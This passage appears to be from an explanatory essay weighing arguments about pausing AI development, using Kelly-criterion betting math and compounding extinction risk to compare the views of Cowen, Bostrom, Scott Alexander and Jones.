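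Cowen is right that refusing AI wouldn't make the world safe, but some paths may be much more dangerous than others, which would be a good reason to avoid them. His point about China is stronger, because a country that pauses alone may give up the benefits without avoiding the risk. Bostrom sees more room for cooperation. If American and Chinese projects were close to building dangerous systems, both countries could suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

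Scott Alexander makes a different objection, that people shouldn't stake everything on even a very good bet. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a gambler wins as much as she stakes whenever it does. If she bets all her money ten times in a row, she ends up with about six times her starting money on average, but only because she has a 0.6% chance of ending up with 1,024 times as much. Otherwise she loses everything. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for making money grow as fast as possible over many bets, she would stake only a fifth of her money each time. Alexander thinks most inventions have been good bets with limited stakes, because their failures did limited harm, whereas pursuing a technology that could destroy the world stakes everything.

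The Kelly criterion maximizes the average logarithm of the gambler's money. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no prize can make up for losing everything. A one-in-three chance of extinction is acceptable in Jones's model, which is also logarithmic, because he treats extinction as a large but finite loss, based on the value people place on their own lives. Treating extinction as infinitely bad would rule out any action that made it even slightly more likely, whatever the benefits. It would also give no guidance if, as Cowen and Bostrom believe, every option carries some risk of extinction.

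Alexander's warning applies best to repeated gambles. If every new generation of AI carried a 5% risk of extinction, each might seem worth the risk by itself, but humanity would have only about a 36% chance of surviving twenty of them. Supporters of AI can reply that developers are making many small bets and can slow down if the early ones go badly. But slowing down helps only if people can recover from those early failures, and they may not know in advance which system will cause the first failure they can't recover from.
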